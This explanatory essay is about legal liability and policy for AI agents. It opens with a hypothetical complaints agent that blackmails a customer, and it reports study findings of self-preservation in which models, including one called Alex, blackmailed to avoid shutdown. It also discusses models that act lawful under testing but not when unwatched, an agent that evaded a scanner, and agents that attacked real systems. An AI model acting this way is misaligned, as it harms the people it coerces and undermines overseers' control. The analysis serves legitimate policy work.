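Suppose the firm tells its complaints agent to close cases quickly and lets it send replies without review. The agent finds in old correspondence that a customer once claimed a refund for a parcel that had arrived. It writes to the customer that it will tell her employer about this unless she drops a new claim for £400. Nobody at the firm asked for this threat or saw it before she did.

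DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's commentary on Anthropic's study, calls agents a new source of ethical risk and potential liability for those who deploy them. The table lists the main possibilities, though the details vary by country.

| Party | Possible basis of liability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Negligence or misuse of personal data | In negligence, the customer must prove carelessness and a type of harm the law compensates |
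| An employee who ran the agent | Criminal or civil liability for knowingly letting threats continue | Nobody knew before the first email |
| The developer | Negligence or a defective product | The firm chose the agent's permissions; product laws often exclude mere distress |
| An attacker who planted instructions | Criminal charges and damages | Finding the attacker |
| The AI agent | None at present | It is not a legal person and owns nothing |

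Criminal law is hard to apply to this case. In England, a "person" commits blackmail by making an unwarranted demand with menaces, with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. The US federal offence of sending extortionate threats also requires an intent to extort. The email contains a demand and a threat, but no person made the demand, and nobody at the firm had the required intent. Other offences raise the same problem, such as "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation under the main US computer-crime statute.

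The English offence also requires the gain or loss to be in money or other property. The £400 claim would meet this requirement, but Alex's demand that Johnson cancel its shutdown probably would not, even if it had come from a human employee trying to keep a favourite piece of software running.

A company is a legal person, but courts usually need a human whose state of mind they can attribute to it. US federal courts can convict a company for a crime that an employee or agent committed within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that US courts often consult, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If an AI agent made a threat on its own that helped the company, a prosecutor would therefore find no guilty employee or legal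 agent behind it.

The legal position changes after the customer complains, because a manager who reads her complaint knows what the agent can do. Leaving it running may not amount to blackmail, which requires a purpose, but it could support a charge based on recklessness and would greatly strengthen a civil claim.

Lawyers disagree about whether an agent can be said to intend anything. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes a run in which GPT-4.5's written reasoning weighed the risk of unethical behaviour against the threat to its existence before it wrote the blackmail email. Salib argues that any court would treat such words as evidence of intent if a human had written them. He does not claim that models have real intentions, and he accepts that their written reasoning may not reflect what drives them. DLA Piper takes the opposite view, that a model only continues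 statistical patterns and has no understanding of harm.

Courts need not settle this dispute while the offences apply only to persons. Salib suggests changing that by placing legal duties on AI systems themselves, as the law does with corporations. But a corporation has assets to lose and directors who respond to fines. An AI agent has neither, so a firm might try to avoid liability by blaming an agent that cannot pay.

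Civil law depends less on intent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$812 and the decision does not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply naturally to the complaints agent. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

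Foreseeability would probably be the main dispute in a negligence case. The customer's lawyer could cite Anthropic's 2025 study, the cyber agencies' advice on approvals, and the published incidents. The firm could reply that newer Claude models score zero on the blackmail test and that nobody has confirmed a case in ordinary use. The customer has the stronger argument if the firm gave the agent old correspondence it did not need and let it send anything to anyone. If the firm had limited the agent's access and tested it on difficult cases, it could show that it took reasonable care.

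In the EU, she might do better under data protection law, which allows compensation for distress and requires the firm to prove it was not responsible. A claim against the developer would be harder. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules cover software and do not require proof of fault. But they compensate only for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so fear and embarrassment alone would not be enough.

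### Agents built to refuse illegal acts

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, has published a proposal to prevent such acts. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings should comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Agents would serve their users but refuse illegal instructions. The law would place duties directly on agents without giving them the rights of a legal person.

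O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that government is the most urgent case for requiring agents to obey the law. They want officials to verify that agents will do so, even when instructed not to, before giving them government power. Human officials can refuse an unlawful order, which limits what their superiors can do. A government staffed by agents that obey every instruction would lose that protection.

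The complaints agent's case is slightly different because nobody instructed it to break the law. It would have to recognise that its own plan was blackmail and abandon the plan. Training that reliably taught agents to do this would cover more crimes than any list in a system prompt.

One objection is that laws are too numerous, vague and inconsistent for an agent to follow them all. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay on the idea, a critic argued that a well-designed AI would follow any obviously good law anyway, because people want it to. The author replied that the proposal concerns a defined set of rules, not every law. That makes the task easier, but someone has to choose the rules, and an agent that answers customers in several countries may need a different set for each.

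The technical objection is more serious. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law can give an agent duties without making it a person, but doubts whether developers can make obedience last. An agent might appear lawful in tests and break the law when oversight weakens. The 2025 experiments support her concern, because models often identified blackmail as wrong and did it anyway.

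An agent that knows the law perfectly can still break it if it is wrong about the facts. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while treating them as simulated. Felipe Fernandez, a technology chief at Fortinet, told the Washington conference covered by MeriTalk that "You can't expect the model to protect itself" and recommended placing controls outside the model. Fortinet sells security products, but the incidents support his advice.

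O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI "plausibly desirable". Its supporters do not present it as a finished technology. A reasonable first use would be as a test for buyers. A government department could give an agent unlawful instructions, some plain and some disguised as routine work, and reject the agent if it carried them out.

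### Treating an agent as an insider

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* proposes extending US insider-risk rules for employees and contractors to AI. Apollo tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. An insider risk arises when someone with authorised access uses it, deliberately or by accident, in a way that damages national security. Because this definition includes accidents, investigators would not have to prove what a model intended.

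Apollo Research argues that AI models already have such access. They run on classified US military networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the military's GenAI.mil platform. But most of the insider-risk rules Apollo examined refer to "a person" or define an insider as "personnel". A programme that follows this wording may monitor the employee who uses an agent but make nobody responsible for monitoring the agent.

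Under the proposal, an agency would test each model for misuse of access in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions, and maintain controls that limit the damage if a model gets past the tests and monitoring. The agency would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain such a model and review the case.

This would close a gap and build on offices and procedures that already exist. However, Apollo Research goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Vetting a person can involve looking at debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, none of which a model has in the same sense. The threat of prison may deter an employee but has no clear equivalent for a model. An agency may also run thousands of copies of one model, so that a single fault appears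 in every copy at once, whereas dishonest employees usually act alone or in small groups. Testing is also a weaker check on models, since they often recognise tests.

Apollo Research itself cautions that misbehaviour in controlled tests does not necessarily mean a model will behave that way in use. Insider-risk programmes are also a poor match for the incidents of 2026, because they protect the organisation that grants the access, while many of the agents in those incidents harmed outsiders. Rules modelled on insider risk would have suited the case of Alex, which acted against its employer. They would do less to protect the Philadelphia police or the companies that Claude attacked, unless an agency also treated harm to outsiders as grounds for removing a model.

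### The case against binding rules

The simplest argument against binding rules is their cost. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) warns that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. A $100,000 audit, for example, would take 1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 million, but only 0.01% for a company with sales of $1 billion. Large developers and deployers could absorb the expense, and might welcome a rule that kept smaller rivals out.

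Legislation is also slow. The EU adopted its high-risk rules in 2024, and the first of them will apply more than three years later. A law that had fixed the details of agent security in 2024 would probably have missed agents that share a message board or split a token to get past a scanner. NIST also admits that technology cannot yet meet all of NIST's principles, which is another reason for caution. A law that required them now would be impossible to follow or would lead companies to comply only on paper.

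Competition between countries is another reason governments may avoid strict legal duties. If one government imposes them, developers may release products elsewhere first, and local companies may lose access to useful tools. Agencies can revise voluntary guidance within months, and small firms can adopt the parts that suit their work.

These are better reasons to write rules carefully than to have none. A law can adjust duties to the access a company's agents have and to the company's size, as California does by giving smaller businesses longer to complete their first audit. It can also avoid technical detail and set requirements that would not become obsolete with the next model, such as naming a responsible manager, keeping logs the agent cannot alter and being able to stop the agent.

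Relying on advice also has drawbacks. The Illumio survey suggests that many organisations deploy AI tools before they have the right safeguards. A firm that pays for review and monitoring can lose business to one that pays for neither, while customers and strangers bear much of the risk. Liability can correct some of this, but only after someone has suffered harm, and only if that person learns that an agent was involved and can afford to sue.

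The strongest case is for a few duties based on what an agent can do. A rule could cover any agent that can both read confidential information and contact people outside the organisation, whatever its official purpose. The deployer would have to name a manager, limit the agent's access to what its job needs, and keep a log. Complying might take the firm with the complaints mailbox a few days. The rule would also cover Alex, which might fall outside the EU's high-risk rules.
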